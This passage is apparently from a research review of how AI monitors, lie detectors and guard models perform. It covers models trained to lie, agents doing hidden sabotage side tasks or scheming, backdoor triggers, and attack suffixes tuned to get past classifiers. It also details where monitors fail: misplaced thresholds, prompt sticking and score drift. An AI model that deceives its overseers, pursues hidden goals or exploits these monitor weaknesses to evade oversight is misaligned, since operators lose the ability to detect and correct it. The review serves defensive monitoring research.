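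- The unrelated-questions classifier asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the possible lie, and uses the probabilities of its answers.

The researchers trained a separate version of each detector that needed training for every model, always on prompted lies. The table compares their median results on other prompted lies and on the models trained to lie. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest replies passed, so guessing scores 0.50.

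| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The Apollo probe's decisions were almost worthless on trained lies, but its ranking was still somewhat useful. The probe therefore failed partly because its threshold was badly placed, a problem that also affected the design's original results.

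To test whether the fine-tuning or the subject of the lies made them hard to detect, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the gender secret in its system prompt. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier still did no better than guessing, with balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51, so they fail on this kind of lie even without fine-tuning. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, so in its case the fine-tuning itself seems to have made the lies harder to detect.

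The prompted judge's balanced accuracy was 0.82 on trained lies, down from 0.97 and 0.95 on prompted lies from the two underlying Qwen models. The trained detectors lost much more accuracy. However, Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that the test favoured the judge, because they kept only lies that the written reasoning revealed, and the judge was the only detector that read the reasoning.

Reading the model's reasoning seems to have helped the judge considerably. On prompted lies from Llama 3.3, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3, which gave no such reasoning, the judge scored between 0.52 and 0.60, while the Apollo probe scored between 0.74 and 0.84. The judge is instructed not to count honest mistakes as lies, but without the reasoning it has little basis for telling the two apart. Its strict cut-off of 8 may also have lowered its scores. A prompted monitor that reads reasoning and one that reads only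 replies should therefore be tested separately, even if they use the same model and prompt.

All four detectors were somewhat better at catching instructed lies from more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71 across 31 open models of 2 billion to a trillion parameters. None of these models was trying to defeat the detectors. The 13 models trained to lie were all about the same size, so nobody knows whether the trend extends to lies learned in training. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current detectors may help in a wider audit but can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

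### Censored models and a public contest

Detection results are better for lies that researchers did not create. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3 models that often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer the same questions correctly, which suggests that they contain the correct information. A censored model prompted to classify its own replies did almost as well as an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements were about as accurate and needed less computation, so trained detectors can transfer to a new kind of falsehood.

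This test is easier in one respect, because the facts are public. A detector could do well by recognising false statements without detecting whether the model believed them.

A prompted detector can score almost perfectly on one set of lies and do little better than chance on another. This happened in a public lie-detection contest in July 2026, which used data modelled on Liars' Bench. According to EleutherAI, a research group that took part, the organisers' prompted judge had an AUROC between 0.95 and 0.97 on one validation dataset, depending on which model was lying, and between 0.53 and 0.61 on the other, where 0.5 is chance.

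Better instructions recovered much of the loss. The rules allowed only a small judge, Qwen 3.5 with 9 billion parameters. EleutherAI divided its task into three steps. The judge first answered the user's question without seeing the suspect's reply, then rewrote the reply as a list of factual claims, and then decided whether any of them was false or misleading. This raised the AUROC on the harder dataset to between 0.86 and 0.92. EleutherAI also tested five linear probes, and on at least one unfamiliar dataset each tended to score honest replies as more deceptive than lies.

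The team that finished first on the contest's validation leaderboard combined extensive prompting with a LoRA fine-tune. Among methods without access to the suspect model's internals, it reached an AUROC of about 0.95, against 0.93 for EleutherAI. Both teams had improved their systems through repeated submissions to that leaderboard, and EleutherAI wrote its account before the organisers announced results on the hidden test data. Still, the result is a counterexample to any simple rule that fine-tuning harms lie detection.

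Both approaches worked on lies that a judge could often check against facts it had. EleutherAI warns that such checks will be less useful when the suspect has more information than the judge, or when an agent misleads people about a long task by leaving things out without making a false claim.

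## Can a monitor be fine-tuned and still follow new instructions?

Fine-tuning on one classification question can improve a monitor's answers to others, but it can also teach the monitor to ignore its prompt. Martin and Roger found both effects in Qwen3 models. Training on cyber-harm conversations improved performance on AI agents' transcripts three quarters as much as training on such transcripts did. But when asked whether a user was French, a trained model still answered whether the conversation was harmful. Further training on general instructions largely fixed this. Guard models that read a new policy with each input can also fail to apply it, especially when the policy is long and its rules depend on each other.

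### One question in training and another in the test

Martin and Roger trained Qwen3 models with 8, 32 and 235 billion parameters to answer "1" or "0" under a written prompt. They used their synthetic cyber-harm conversations, a similar set about chemical weapons, and 25,000 film reviews labelled by sentiment, which they included because the task is unrelated to harm.

The main test used transcripts from ControlArena, in which an AI agent works on a coding task and sometimes also does something nobody asked for. The transcripts come from four environments, two for training and two for testing. The prompt also changes from the cyber prompt, which is for deciding whether to block a user's request. The ControlArena prompt describes sabotage, hidden side tasks and attempts to evade oversight, and includes an instruction to compare the user's request with the agent's actions.

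Training on cyber harm alone recovered 75% of the gain from training on agent transcripts, where

share recovered = (score after cyber training − score before) / (score after agent training − score before)

For instance, if the AUROC had been 0.80 before training and 0.92 after training on agent transcripts, cyber training would have raised it to 0.89. The test environments were unfamiliar to both models, so 75% is a share of the gain from training on related data, not on data from the test environments themselves. Martin and Roger also chose the learning rate that worked best on the agent test set, and their results were very sensitive to it. An operator with no labelled agent transcripts couldn't choose the learning rate this way.

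The other two training sets transferred less well to agent transcripts, but training on film reviews helped a surprising amount on a different test. In this test, a model reasons about a biology question and sometimes also works secretly on a maths problem, which the monitor has to notice. Martin and Roger think the improvement is partly due to the untrained monitor's poor calibration on this data. Calibration can't be the whole explanation, because shifting every score by the same amount leaves AUROC unchanged. Practice at sorting any text into two classes may also have helped.

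Cyber data was also useful alongside agent transcripts. The 8-billion-parameter model was still improving on both monitoring tests at 14 cyber examples for every agent transcript. A team with a few thousand labelled agent transcripts could therefore gain from adding tens of thousands of cheaper examples from a neighbouring task, as long as each example keeps its own prompt.

Some resistance to attack also carried over. Martin and Roger trained the monitor on cyber data in which the users' messages included text designed to fool it. The monitor then resisted similar text in the agent's messages, in a different kind of transcript. The effect depended on the learning rate, and at some settings training without these attacks worked nearly as well.

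### Better reasoning from training on answers

Training on single-token answers, without any reasoning, also improved the model when it reasoned before answering. Cyber training raised the 8-billion-parameter model's AUROC with reasoning from 0.84 to 0.94.

To find the source of such gains, Martin and Roger had the model reason about each transcript eight times. Before training, its reasoning mentioned an agent's side task in only some attempts. After training on classification, nearly all attempts mentioned the task, and those that did were more likely than before to end in a high score. Scores for harmless transcripts also rose a little but stayed well below 50 out of 100.

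Fine-tuning also changed how the models summarised transcripts, which matters because some monitoring systems summarise long transcripts before judging them. Models trained on agent transcripts mentioned dangerous actions more often in their summaries. Models trained on cyber harm mentioned these actions no more often than before, but described them as suspicious more often. So cyber training seems to have changed how the models judged dangerous actions more than whether they noticed them.

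Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for reaching the right label through reasoning, did about as well as one-token training. One-token training followed by reinforcement learning worked best, though Martin and Roger had not tuned their reinforcement learning much. They also tried training without human labels. The model used reasoning to label the data, was trained to give those labels in one token, and then repeated the process. After five rounds, it did nearly as well as a model trained on the true labels.

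### Overflow and sticking

A fine-tuned model can infer its task from the training examples instead of the prompt. If every example comes with the same question, the model can reach a low loss without using the question. Martin and Roger describe two resulting failures.

In overflow, the model applies a broader rule than the one in the prompt. After training on cyber data with the question "Is this a cyber attack?", a model began to answer yes to conversations about chemical weapons and misinformation. The training data contained only cyber attacks and harmless conversations, so "cyber attack" and "anything harmful" fit the labels equally well.

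Sticking means that the model ignores a new question when the conversation resembles its training data. Martin and Roger showed a trained model cyber-harm conversations and asked, "Is the user French?" The model tended to answer yes when the conversation was harmful, though it had answered correctly before training. The agent transcripts did not cause sticking, apparently because they were different enough from the cyber conversations.

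Overflow may also explain some of the successful transfer, because a model that has learned to flag anything harmful will catch many dangerous agents regardless of its prompt. One could test this by running the trained model on the agent transcripts with the old cyber prompt. If it performed as well as it did with the new instructions, those instructions would not have improved its performance.

### How to test for them

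To test for overflow, an operator scores two sets of conversations before and after training: harmful ones that the prompt excludes, such as requests for nerve agents under a cyber-only prompt, and harmless ones. If scores rise only for the excluded harms, the rule has become too broad. If they rise for both sets, the model has become more likely to flag conversations regardless of content.

Sticking can be tested by asking the monitor a new question about familiar conversations. The conversations should cover all four combinations of yes and no answers to the old and new questions, or it will be hard to tell which question the monitor is answering. The table gives invented scores for "Is the user French?" Each score is the log-odds of yes, ln(P(yes)/P(no)), so positive numbers mean yes.

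| | French user | Other user |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | +5 | +3 |
| Harmless conversation | −2 | −4 |

The score rises by 2 on average when the user is French and by 7 when the conversation is harmful, though harmfulness should make no difference. This monitor still mostly scores harmfulness, as it did under its old task. Testing it only on harmless conversations would have hidden the problem, because it would have correctly ranked French users above the others.

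Small changes to the prompt won't expose either failure. When Martin and Roger paraphrased the instructions, or asked for "yes" and "no" instead of "1" and "0", the trained model did as well as before. Paraphrasing doesn't change the question, so a model can pass even if its answers don't depend on the question. Ordinary benchmarks may also miss these failures. A model trained on 42,000 cyber examples scored 0.856 on IFEval, a test of following instructions, against 0.854 before training, but IFEval doesn't combine a new question with the kind of conversation the model was trained on.

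Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, ran a similar test on guard models that read a list of rules. They took conversations that broke a rule, deleted only that rule from the list, and checked whether the verdict changed to "safe". The verdict changed in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B with a prompt alone and 82% when that model reasoned first, but in only 36% for DynaGuard-8B, which was fine-tuned to apply written policies. Rearranging the rules also lowered DynaGuard's accuracy by 7.4 points, compared with 2.8 for Qwen3-4B without reasoning.

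Li and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning eroded DynaGuard's ability to use a policy. But the models differ in size, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. Deleting a rule is also a useful test only when the monitor flagged the original conversation, because a monitor that labels everything safe would always be right after the deletion. On a version of the DynaBench benchmark that includes deleted and rearranged rules, DynaGuard-8B had an F1 of 57% and Qwen3-4B only 27%. DynaGuard was the better detector overall, even if its answers depended less on which rules were in force.

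### Why instruction training comes second

To correct overflow and sticking, Martin and Roger train on general instructions as well as classification. In their experiments, this largely fixed both problems but slightly worsened performance on the original task. However, simply shuffling the two kinds of data together lost most of the benefit of the classification examples.

The reason is that training averages the loss over tokens. Each classification example contributed one token, the "1" or "0", while an answer to a general instruction averaged about 4,000. The 3,000 classification examples therefore contributed 3,000 tokens, and the 200,000 instruction examples contributed about 800 million.

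Suppose each training step uses a batch of 64 examples. A shuffled batch would contain about one classification example, and the loss would average its single answer token with some 252,000 other tokens. In a batch of only classification examples, each answer would count for 1/64 of the loss, about 4,000 times as much.

Training on all the classification data before the instruction data avoids this dilution. The instruction data then corrects the model's tendency to ignore the prompt, while preserving most of the classification gain. At all three model sizes, this order did about as well as classification training alone and clearly better than shuffling the two datasets together. Multiplying the classification loss by 125 in shuffled batches also reduced the dilution. The 235-billion-parameter model kept much more of the gain after instruction training than the 8-billion one, though Martin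 and Roger lacked the budget for repeated runs at the larger size.

Developers who fine-tune an ordinary chat model are roughly following the opposite order, since the model has already learned to follow instructions. The models that overflowed and stuck had been trained in that order, so earlier instruction training doesn't prevent the failures.

The second stage was unusually gentle because Martin and Roger discarded the answers in a public instruction dataset and had the same Qwen model write new ones. This way, the training didn't also teach another model's style. A developer who used the original answers might lose more of the classification gain. The experiment used agent transcripts as its classification examples, so it doesn't show whether gains carried over from cyber data would survive as well.

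### Why this training transferred when lie detection did not

Hopkins and colleagues also used LoRA to train lie detectors to give one-token answers, but the detectors improved little on new kinds of lies. Assuming their AUROC started at 0.60 on new lies, as it did on familiar ones, its rise to between 0.70 and 0.75 was roughly 29% to 43% of the rise to 0.95 on familiar lies. The corresponding figure for cyber harm was 75%. The gap is probably smaller than it looks, because Martin and Roger's comparison model also had to deal with new environments, which made the full gain smaller and easier to match.

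Similarity between the training and test data is the best-supported explanation, because it predicts transfer within each study. Training on cyber data improved results on agent transcripts more than training on film reviews did, and detectors trained on one kind of feigned inability recognised another. It is less clear whether the tasks in one study were more similar to each other than those in the other study. Cyber conversations and agent transcripts look quite different and share mostly subject matter, such as unauthorised access. Nobody measured similarity in advance, so it is easy to call two tasks similar after seeing that transfer worked.

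Label noise differs between the studies. Martin and Roger's labels come largely from how the data was made, since the agent either had a side task or did not. Hopkins and colleagues changed about a quarter of their labels on review, and Cooney and colleagues found many doubtful labels in another collection of lies. But random errors can't explain the failure, because they would have lowered the scores on familiar lies too. Errors that follow a pattern within one kind of lie could still explain it.

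The form of the question may also matter. Martin and Roger always asked about somebody else's conversation, whereas Hopkins and colleagues' detectors answered questions such as "Did you lie?" about their own replies. Without fine-tuning, models did better when asked about another AI. That comparison doesn't show how much asking this way would help after fine-tuning, so the existing results can't separate this explanation from label problems.

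Varied prompts can't explain the 75%, because that model had trained on one dataset with one prompt. They may still help when a developer combines several tasks. Another difference is that the agent test included new instructions describing the new harm, while the lie detectors were tested on new lies with the same general question. A familiar question might lead a model to apply its old rule, as a familiar conversation does in sticking, but neither study tested this.

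To separate these causes, researchers could train one base model on lies with labels they trust, keep every question about another AI, and change one condition at a time. Testing the effect of instruction training afterwards would take little extra effort.

### Guard models that read a new policy

Another approach is to train a guard model on many policies, so that it has to read the one it receives. Published scores are often weak evidence of whether this works. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) points out that developers usually train and test even "configurable" guards under a single policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses a stricter test for images, in which changing the policy reverses the correct answer for the same picture. It also tests policy definitions left out of training.

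For text, *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) provides three policies for each of 1,000 conversations. The first has about 16 independent rules. The second adds exceptions and conditions, so a deadline might suspend one rule and activate another. The third has a similar structure but uses the terms of an invented framework that no model can have seen in training. The table shows how often two models identified exactly the right set of broken rules, either when given the whole policy or when judging one rule at a time with the relevant context supplied.

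| Policy | GPT-5.5, whole policy | GPT-5.5, one rule at a time | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent rules | 54.0% | 47.8% | 38.6% | 46.5% |
| Exceptions and conditions | 35.3% | 51.5% | 2.0% | 42.3% |
| Invented framework | 12.9% | 12.1% | 0.2% | 8.0% |

To get a case right, a monitor must judge every rule correctly. One that judged each rule correctly 95% of the time would get all 16 right in 44% of cases, and all 29 rules of the average second policy in 23%. Longer policies therefore explain some of the decline, but not gpt-oss-safeguard's fall to 2%. It could judge most of the rules when someone had already worked out which exceptions applied, so its main difficulty was combining the rules. Working out the exceptions in advance helped much less with the invented framework, where both models also had trouble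 with the unfamiliar concepts.

GPT-5.5, a general model with only a prompt, did better with whole policies. But Zhang and colleagues did not test the model that OpenAI fine-tuned to make gpt-oss-safeguard, so their result doesn't show that policy training caused the weakness. OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) does compare gpt-oss-safeguard with that original model. On its test with several policies at once, training helped the smaller version almost as much as the larger one and raised its score to 43.6%, slightly above GPT-5's 43.2%. OpenAI does not say whether the training included those policies.

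OpenAI also found that this training weakened some other kinds of instruction-following. When a system message told the larger model never to output a certain phrase and a user tried to trick it into doing so, the model resisted 81% of the time, down from 91% before training. But it became better at keeping a password secret. These tests treat the model as a chatbot, which OpenAI advises against, but a monitor also reads text from people who may want to mislead it.

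In other comparisons, neither prompted nor fine-tuned monitors were reliably better at applying a new policy. *SafePro* (2026) tested monitors on unsafe instructions to agents doing professional work. Given a policy written for the task, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard model detected 50.5% of these instructions, while Qwen3Guard, which has fixed harm categories, detected 10.9%. In *AdaGuard* (2026), a trained 8-billion-parameter guard was more accurate than a prompted GPT-5.2 on one set of custom policies, but GPT-5.2 had the higher F1 on DynaBench.

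Li and colleagues tried to prevent a guard model from memorising rules by never showing it the same list of rules twice. They also made it name the rule that a conversation broke. On web-agent transcripts absent from training, their 4-billion-parameter model had an F1 of 77.9%, compared with 53.5% for prompted Qwen3-4B and 87.8% for prompted GPT-4o. DynaGuard's 4-billion-parameter version scored 77.0%, so Li and colleagues' training method added little there. On the version of DynaBench with deleted and rearranged rules, their model was 72.2% accurate, compared with 71.8% for DynaGuard-8B, which is twice its size.

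### Guard models that reason first

Teaching a guard model to reason before it answers can make it worse on new data, partly because of the same dilution that affected Martin and Roger's shuffled batches. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained ARBITER from Llama-3.1-8B. It uses fixed instructions rather than a policy supplied with each input. For each prompt, ARBITER writes short cases for calling it safe and for calling it unsafe, compares them, and then gives a label with the words that support it.

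In ordinary training, the reasoning dominates the loss because it has many more tokens than the label. ARBITER's training averages the loss separately for the reasoning, the label and the other parts of the output, then adds the averages with a low weight on reasoning. Islam and colleagues trained versions on each of three datasets and tested them on all three. The table averages F1 scores separately for the three pairings where the training and test datasets match and the six where they differ.

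| Training | Familiar data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, ordinary loss | 84.4% | 75.3% |
| Simple reasoning, ordinary loss | 74.5% | 67.3% |
| Simple reasoning, separate losses | 86.4% | 75.1% |
| Safe and unsafe cases, ordinary loss | 77.6% | 71.3% |
| Safe and unsafe cases, separate losses (ARBITER) | 86.0% | 76.8% |

With the ordinary loss, both kinds of reasoning did worse than no reasoning. Separate losses made up most of the difference, but ARBITER beat the model without reasoning by only 1.5 points on new data, and most of that lead came from the versions trained on ToxicChat. A model trained on WildGuardMix without reasoning scored 3 points higher on ToxicChat than ARBITER. The comparison doesn't include a model trained with separate losses but no reasoning, which might do as well, since formatting and explanations also dilute the label's share of the ordinary loss. ARBITER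 took about 0.66 seconds per prompt, ten times as long as a model that answers directly.

Martin and Roger trained only the answer, which avoids the dilution and can still improve the reasoning. Their evidence comes mostly from Qwen3, which can answer with or without reasoning. In a preliminary test on gpt-oss-20b, which is built to always reason, the gains with reasoning were small and inconsistent.

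Trained monitors can also do well at detecting scheming, in which an AI agent secretly pursues goals of its own. *Training deliberative monitors for black box scheming* describes a monitor trained from Qwen3.5-27B that reads only an agent's actions. Across six datasets unlike its training data, it beat prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro and several small prompted models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, and cost less to run. Stronger prompted models, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, did better but cost more.

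## Why does a threshold set on familiar data fail on new data?

A threshold set on familiar data can fail when the monitor's scores shift on new data. If the monitor scores new conversations lower than comparable familiar ones, fewer scores reach the threshold, so it can miss most of the harmful conversations even if it still ranks them above harmless ones as well as before. An operator can fix this by lowering the threshold. If the monitor has become worse at ranking, no threshold will restore its earlier performance. AUROC measures ranking without using a threshold, so it detects only the second problem.

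### Two causes of the same missed cases

Suppose a monitor's scores follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1. Harmless conversations have a mean score of 0 and harmful ones a mean of 3. The operator sets the threshold at 2.33, so the monitor flags 1% of harmless conversations and 75% of harmful ones. The table shows what happens at that threshold when the scores change. The last column gives the recall after the operator resets the threshold to 1% false positives on the new data.

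| Change in scores | AUROC | False positives | Recall | Recall after resetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 1% | 75% | 75% |
| All fall by 1 | 0.98 | 0.04% | 37% | 75% |
| All rise by 1 | 0.98 | 9% | 95% | 75% |
| Only harmful ones fall by 1 | 0.92 | 1% | 37% | 37% |

Recall drops to 37% in two of these rows, but a new threshold fixes the problem only in the row where all the scores fall. When only the harmful scores fall, lowering the threshold to 1.33 restores 75% recall, but the monitor then flags 9% of harmless conversations. When all the scores fall, false positives almost disappear at the old threshold, and an operator could easily mistake this for an improvement.

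False positives matter more when harm is rare. Suppose 1,000 out of a million conversations are harmful and the monitor catches 900 of them. At a 1% false positive rate, it also flags 9,990 harmless conversations, so about 8% of its flags are correct. At 5%, it flags 49,950 harmless conversations, and fewer than 2% of its flags are correct. Reviewers would then have to read an average of about 57 flagged conversations to find a harmful one, up from 12.

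### How far thresholds miss on real traffic

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. They then applied the thresholds to harmless prompts from real users. One jailbreak detector, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 stored prompts, half of them malicious. On four chat models, it flagged between 12% and 27% of the real users' harmless prompts. Chance can't explain this, because a threshold set for 5% on 200 prompts would usually give an actual rate between 2% and 9%. In the million-conversation example, at a false positive rate of 27%, about one flag in 300 would be correct.

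With the same thresholds, MTK caught an average of 96.5% of attacks across twelve kinds of jailbreak on Llama 2, but some of that success may have come from a threshold that was too low for real traffic. When Tehabsim and colleagues reset the detectors' thresholds on real prompts, they controlled false positives better, but recall was low for some kinds of attack, even where AUROC was high. In the normal model with equal spreads, for example, an AUROC of 0.95 corresponds to a recall of only 50% at a 1% false positive rate.

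A backdoor detector can also rank inputs well even though one threshold may not work for every kind of text. *SpecGuard* (2026) detects backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, by measuring how often the model accepts proposed next tokens. A trigger lowers this acceptance rate. But the normal rate is high for structured tasks and lower and more variable for summaries, so a threshold that suits one may be badly wrong for the other. The detector still ranked well within each kind of text, with an AUROC of 1.00 on maths problems, 0.98 on chats and 0.87 on summaries.

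It is hard to predict which way scores will move. When Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested probes on Gemini, an averaging probe missed attacks in long prompts, while a probe that weights tokens by learned importance flagged too many harmless long prompts. The researchers chose their thresholds on validation data that differs from the test data, so their error rates already include some of the error caused by a misplaced threshold.

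### A misplaced threshold in a published result

A threshold can also be wrong before the data changes. The Apollo probe is one of the lie detectors in the earlier comparison. Its designers reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive replies at a 1% false positive rate, but Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The probe scores a reply by averaging the scores of its tokens, so the threshold should be the score that 1% of harmless replies exceed. The code instead used the score that 1% of individual tokens across all the replies exceed. With the threshold corrected, recall on a dataset of roleplayed deception fell from 96% to 73.2%. The probe's scores, and therefore its AUROC, did not change.

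Pooling can set the threshold too low because long replies contribute more tokens. Suppose 98 harmless replies have 200 tokens each, all scoring 0, and two have 10 tokens each, all scoring 1. The two short replies make up 2% of the replies but only 0.1% of the tokens, so the pooled threshold is 0 and the probe flags both, twice as many as intended. Cooney and colleagues don't say whether this happened. The probe's designers had noted that small choices, such as which layer to read, changed recall a great deal.

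Cooney and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe flagged 1% of replies to Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. On models trained to lie, the probe's AUROC was 0.75 and its balanced accuracy was 0.52. If the scores of both classes were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of 0.68 at the best threshold, but only 0.54 at a threshold with 1% false positives. The low balanced accuracy may therefore be due as much to the choice of a strict threshold as to a shift in the scores.

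### Confidence can stay high when ranking fails

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, describe a ranking failure that an operator could overlook. They trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic comments from a language model's embeddings, then added noise to the embeddings to imitate an update to the model. AUROC fell from 85% to 50%, which is equivalent to random guessing. The classifier's mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and it made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8. Noise pushes scores away from the decision boundary as easily as towards it, so the classifier's answers can become random while its confidence stays fairly high.

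The noise is artificial and much larger than Sahoo and colleagues suggest. They describe it as a turn of about one degree, but their formula adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each of the 896 coordinates of an embedding whose original length is 1. The noise has a length of about 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60, which turns the embedding by about 31 degrees. The formula also draws new noise for every comment, whereas a real update would presumably move similar comments in similar ways. Sahoo and colleagues did not test a real update, and they list the size of real drift as an open question.

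Another of the paper's results is hard to reconcile with its formulas. In one version of the test, the researchers added the same vector to every embedding. With a linear classifier, this shifts all the scores by nearly the same amount, which should make the threshold inaccurate but leave AUROC almost unchanged. Yet the paper reports an AUROC near 50% here too. The experiment is a reason to retest a probe after each update to the underlying model, but it doesn't show how much an update would reduce the probe's accuracy.

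### Coarse ratings from prompted models

An operator using a prompted model often has few thresholds to choose from, because the model gives many conversations exactly the same score. This probably happened in MOOD. If 97% of harmless conversations score 0, 2.5% score 20 and 0.5% score 80, an operator who wants 1% false positives must accept either 3% or 0.5%. Cooney and colleagues chose their prompted judge's threshold by hand, without tuning it on data.

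A finely adjusted threshold may matter less for stronger models. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, asked three reasoning models to rate the risk of 50 attack prompts and 50 harmless ones. OpenAI's o3 gave the attacks an average score of 0.98 and the harmless prompts 0.02, and all three models scored every attack above every harmless prompt.

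Those scores depended on how many tokens the models could use. With a limit of 16, all three used every token on hidden reasoning and returned no score for any prompt. The program that reads the replies may then fill in a default score. In further tests of o3, half of the simple harmless prompts received a score at a limit of 46 tokens, but it took a limit of 117 for half of the attack prompts to receive one. The attacks were longer and ended in strings of odd characters, so harmfulness may not explain the difference. But a limit that works on ordinary prompts could fail mainly on attacks, and if the default is "safe", the monitor will let through every attack that gets no score.

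Rewording a prompt can also act like a change in threshold. The security analyst prompt in *When Benchmarks Lie* made Llama-3.1-8B flag more attacks but also more harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues tried eight other prompts with Gemini and found no significant improvement on their original. The input's language can also matter. At a fixed cut-off of 0.5, GPT-4o mini flagged 84% of Leong's 49 English attack prompts but 63% of the Spanish versions. Without a false positive rate for Spanish, we can't tell whether the model ranked the Spanish prompts worse or just gave them lower scores.

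### Misleading probabilities from guard models

A fine-tuned guard model produces a finely graded probability, but the number often doesn't mean what it appears to. A classifier is well calibrated if it is right in 90% of the cases where it is 90% confident. Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in group) × |accuracy − mean confidence|

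If a model is 95% confident about 100 conversations and right about 80 of them, the gap is 15 points.

In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) measured how closely confidence matched accuracy in nine guard models, all of them now old. Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard gave most of their answers with more than 90% confidence. Even the best-calibrated models had average calibration errors of 14.4% on prompts and 11.4% on replies. The error also depended heavily on the dataset. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on OpenAI's moderation data, so an operator couldn't use results from one to judge how far to trust its probabilities on the other.

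Confidence can also be too low. On a set of jailbreaks, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but a calibration error of 34.9%, which Liu and colleagues cite as a warning about its reliability. With an F1 that high, it was wrong about at most 13% of the prompts, and overconfidence can't add more to the calibration error than the share of wrong answers. At least 21 of the 34.9 points must therefore come from answers that were right more often than their probabilities implied. An operator who acted only on very confident flags would have missed attacks the model had classified correctly.

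Liu and colleagues tested several corrections. Temperature scaling divides every log-odds by the same constant, which makes extreme probabilities milder but doesn't change the ranking or the decisions at a cut-off of 0.5. Contextual calibration asks the model about a blank input and subtracts the resulting log-odds from all the others. This shifts every score equally, so it can change decisions at 0.5. WildGuard gave a blank prompt a 99.5% chance of being safe, so the correction added ln(0.995/0.005) ≈ 5.3 to the log-odds of "unsafe" for every prompt. This overcorrected, and WildGuard's average error on prompts rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. The other five models tested on prompts improved by between 0.2 and 2.9 points.

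Better calibration makes a probability easier to interpret, but neither correction changes how the classifier ranks inputs, so neither can improve recall at a fixed false positive rate on the same data. Liu and colleagues tested only guard models, so their results can't show whether a prompted version of the same model would be better or worse calibrated.

### Detecting a shift from the scores alone

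Operators seldom have labels for live traffic, but they do have the monitor's scores. Leong's method checks whether these have changed.

1. Save a reference set of scores, such as the first 100.
2. Keep a moving window of the latest 100 scores.
3. Compute the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, *D* = max |*F*(recent) − *F*(reference)|, where *F* is the share of scores at or below a given value. *D* is the largest gap between the two shares at any value.
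4. Raise an alarm if *D* exceeds a level that it rarely reaches on unchanged harmless traffic.

In the worked example, *D* is about 0.38 when all the scores fall by 1, apart from chance variation. That would trigger an alarm set at 0.29, a level Leong used in one test. If only the harmful scores fall and one conversation in 1,000 is harmful, *D* is about 0.0004. The method can therefore detect that a threshold is out of date, but it has almost no chance of detecting that a monitor has become worse at recognising rare harm.

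Leong tested it on four fine-tuned classifiers, including Llama Guard 3. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones, such as paraphrased harmful requests, jailbreaks or prompts in Singlish, the English-based creole of Singapore. The alarm sounded in all 800 runs, but Leong counted a detection only if it sounded after the change and a matching unchanged stream triggered no alarm. By that standard, 86.8% of runs were detections. With a window of 100 scores, the average delay was 39.7 prompts, but it varied with the classifier and the type of change. The average was 94 prompts for Llama Guard on Singlish and 24 for a small DeBERTa classifier on jailbreaks.

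These results don't measure how well the method detects a loss of accuracy. Most of the changed prompts were harmful, so a monitor that correctly gave them high scores would also set off the alarm. In one of the five tests, the software cut long prompts short before scoring them, so two thirds of the "harmful" examples contained only harmless text, but the alarm still went off.

The alarm also misses attacks that make harmful prompts score as safe. Leong added the DeBERTa classifier's traffic to a test of this kind, mixing in 22 prompts with suffixes optimised to get past it, and the alarm on DeBERTa's scores missed them in 38 of 40 runs. Comparing DeBERTa's scores with Llama Guard's worked better, as the two differed sharply on 37 of 49 such prompts. However, an attacker who knows about the second classifier can try to fool both.

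Small changes in traffic are also hard to detect. In a simulation, changed prompts had to make up 20% of the traffic before the method caught at least 80% of shifts. CUSUM, an older technique that adds up small deviations over time, needed only 4% but took about 930 prompts to detect the shift. Both percentages are far above the 0.1% of conversations that were harmful in the earlier example.

However, variety in harmless traffic can set off the alarm. When Leong mixed chats, code and creative writing into the harmless traffic, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the alarm's threshold on a representative sample lowered the rate to 2.6%. The alarm's original threshold failed for the same reason that a monitor's threshold does.

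### Adjusting the decisions after an alarm

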